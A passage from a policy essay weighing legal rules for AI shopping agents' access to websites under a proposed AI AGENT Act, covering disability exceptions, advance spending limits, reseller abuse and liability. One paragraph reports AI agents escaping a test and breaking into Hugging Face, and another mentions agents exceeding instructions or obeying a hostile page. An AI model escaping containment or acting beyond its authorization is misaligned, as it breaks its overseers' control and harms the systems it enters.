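| Reseller | No | Contested | Only within the limits for one customer | Contested |
| User who cannot supervise | No, apart from a possible ADA claim | Yes, with proof | Contested | Yes, but with weak safeguards |

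How the exception applies to the blind shopper depends on whether lawmakers base it on disability or need. An exception based on need would let the shop end the protection by labeling the button. One based on disability would let the blind shopper keep using the agent on a fully accessible site, where a sighted customer could not. That difference would be hard to defend on grounds of equality unless the agent made up for some remaining disadvantage, such as the extra time a screen reader takes.

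The overnight shopper's case is contested under the third rule because the shopper is asleep when the agent pays. If lawmakers require the shopper to approve the purchase at that moment, the shop can refuse the agent. If they accept limits the shopper signed in advance, such as one pair for at most $200, the shop has to admit the agent.

The choice between live approval and advance limits also decides whether an agent can act for a user who cannot supervise it, and who may have no other way to buy the shoes. A law that required live approval would need a separate exception for these users, which would bring back the problem of proving who qualifies. The law could avoid this by accepting advance limits from everyone.

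A general right would give this user's agent access, but the right's safeguards work only if somebody uses them. Under Warner's draft, the user receives the record of what the agent did, but someone too ill to supervise the agent may also be too ill to read the record. This user would still need spending limits or a trusted supporter.

The reseller can get around the exception by finding a disabled partner, unless the shop also limits purchases. Under a general right, the result depends on how the shop uses its power to set limits. Suppose it lets each customer's agents open a total of 60 pages an hour for free and charges one cent for each additional page. The reseller's 500 agents open 5,000 pages, so the fee is $49.40. If the reseller earns $20 on each of the 1,000 pairs, it makes $20,000 and will pay the fee. A fee that covers the shop's costs will not protect its other customers, so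 the shop must also be able to refuse further requests and enforce its limit of two pairs. Warner's draft would allow both, since it permits restrictions on use and gives agents no greater rights than their users have.

### What each rule means for autonomous agents

If site owners decide which agents to admit, autonomous agents need their permission first. A customer's agent can reorder coffee from one shop and detergent from another only if both shops have agreed to admit it. The sites would also write the terms on liability, and would probably make the customer responsible for every mistake the agent makes.

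An exception for disabled users would allow some autonomous agents, because some disabled users cannot supervise an agent. Autonomous agents acting for anyone else would still need permission. Lawmakers could combine the exception with spending limits.

Under the third rule, autonomous agents would need permission unless limits the user set in advance counted as presence. If they did, a monthly coffee order would qualify, because a particular person had authorized a particular purchase, but an agent's own decision to buy its user new shoes would not. Whether a person authorized the purchase seems a more sensible test than whether they were looking at a screen, and a site could check it by reading the signed limits.

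A general right would give autonomous agents the same access as supervised ones, subject to registration and rate limits. Registration would let a site complain to someone about a faulty agent, but it would not make the agent safe. Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were not acting for customers, registration would not have stopped them, and a right to enter as a customer would not have made the break-in lawful. But Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the interfaces the bill requires could give attackers another way in.

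The bill leaves open who pays for mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets automated programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The overnight shopper therefore probably has to pay for the pair they told the agent to buy. The Act is much less helpful when an agent exceeds its instructions or obeys a hostile page.

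Signed limits would make it easier to decide who pays for a loss. The user could bear the cost of any purchase within the limits, even if it was disappointing. The agent's maker could pay if the agent went beyond them, and the shop could pay if it accepted an order that the limits plainly ruled out. Lawmakers could also follow open banking by requiring makers to carry insurance and ensuring that the user gets a refund before the companies argue about fault. The early refund would matter most to the user who cannot supervise the agent, because a long dispute over ten unwanted pairs of shoes could be harder for them than the original purchase.
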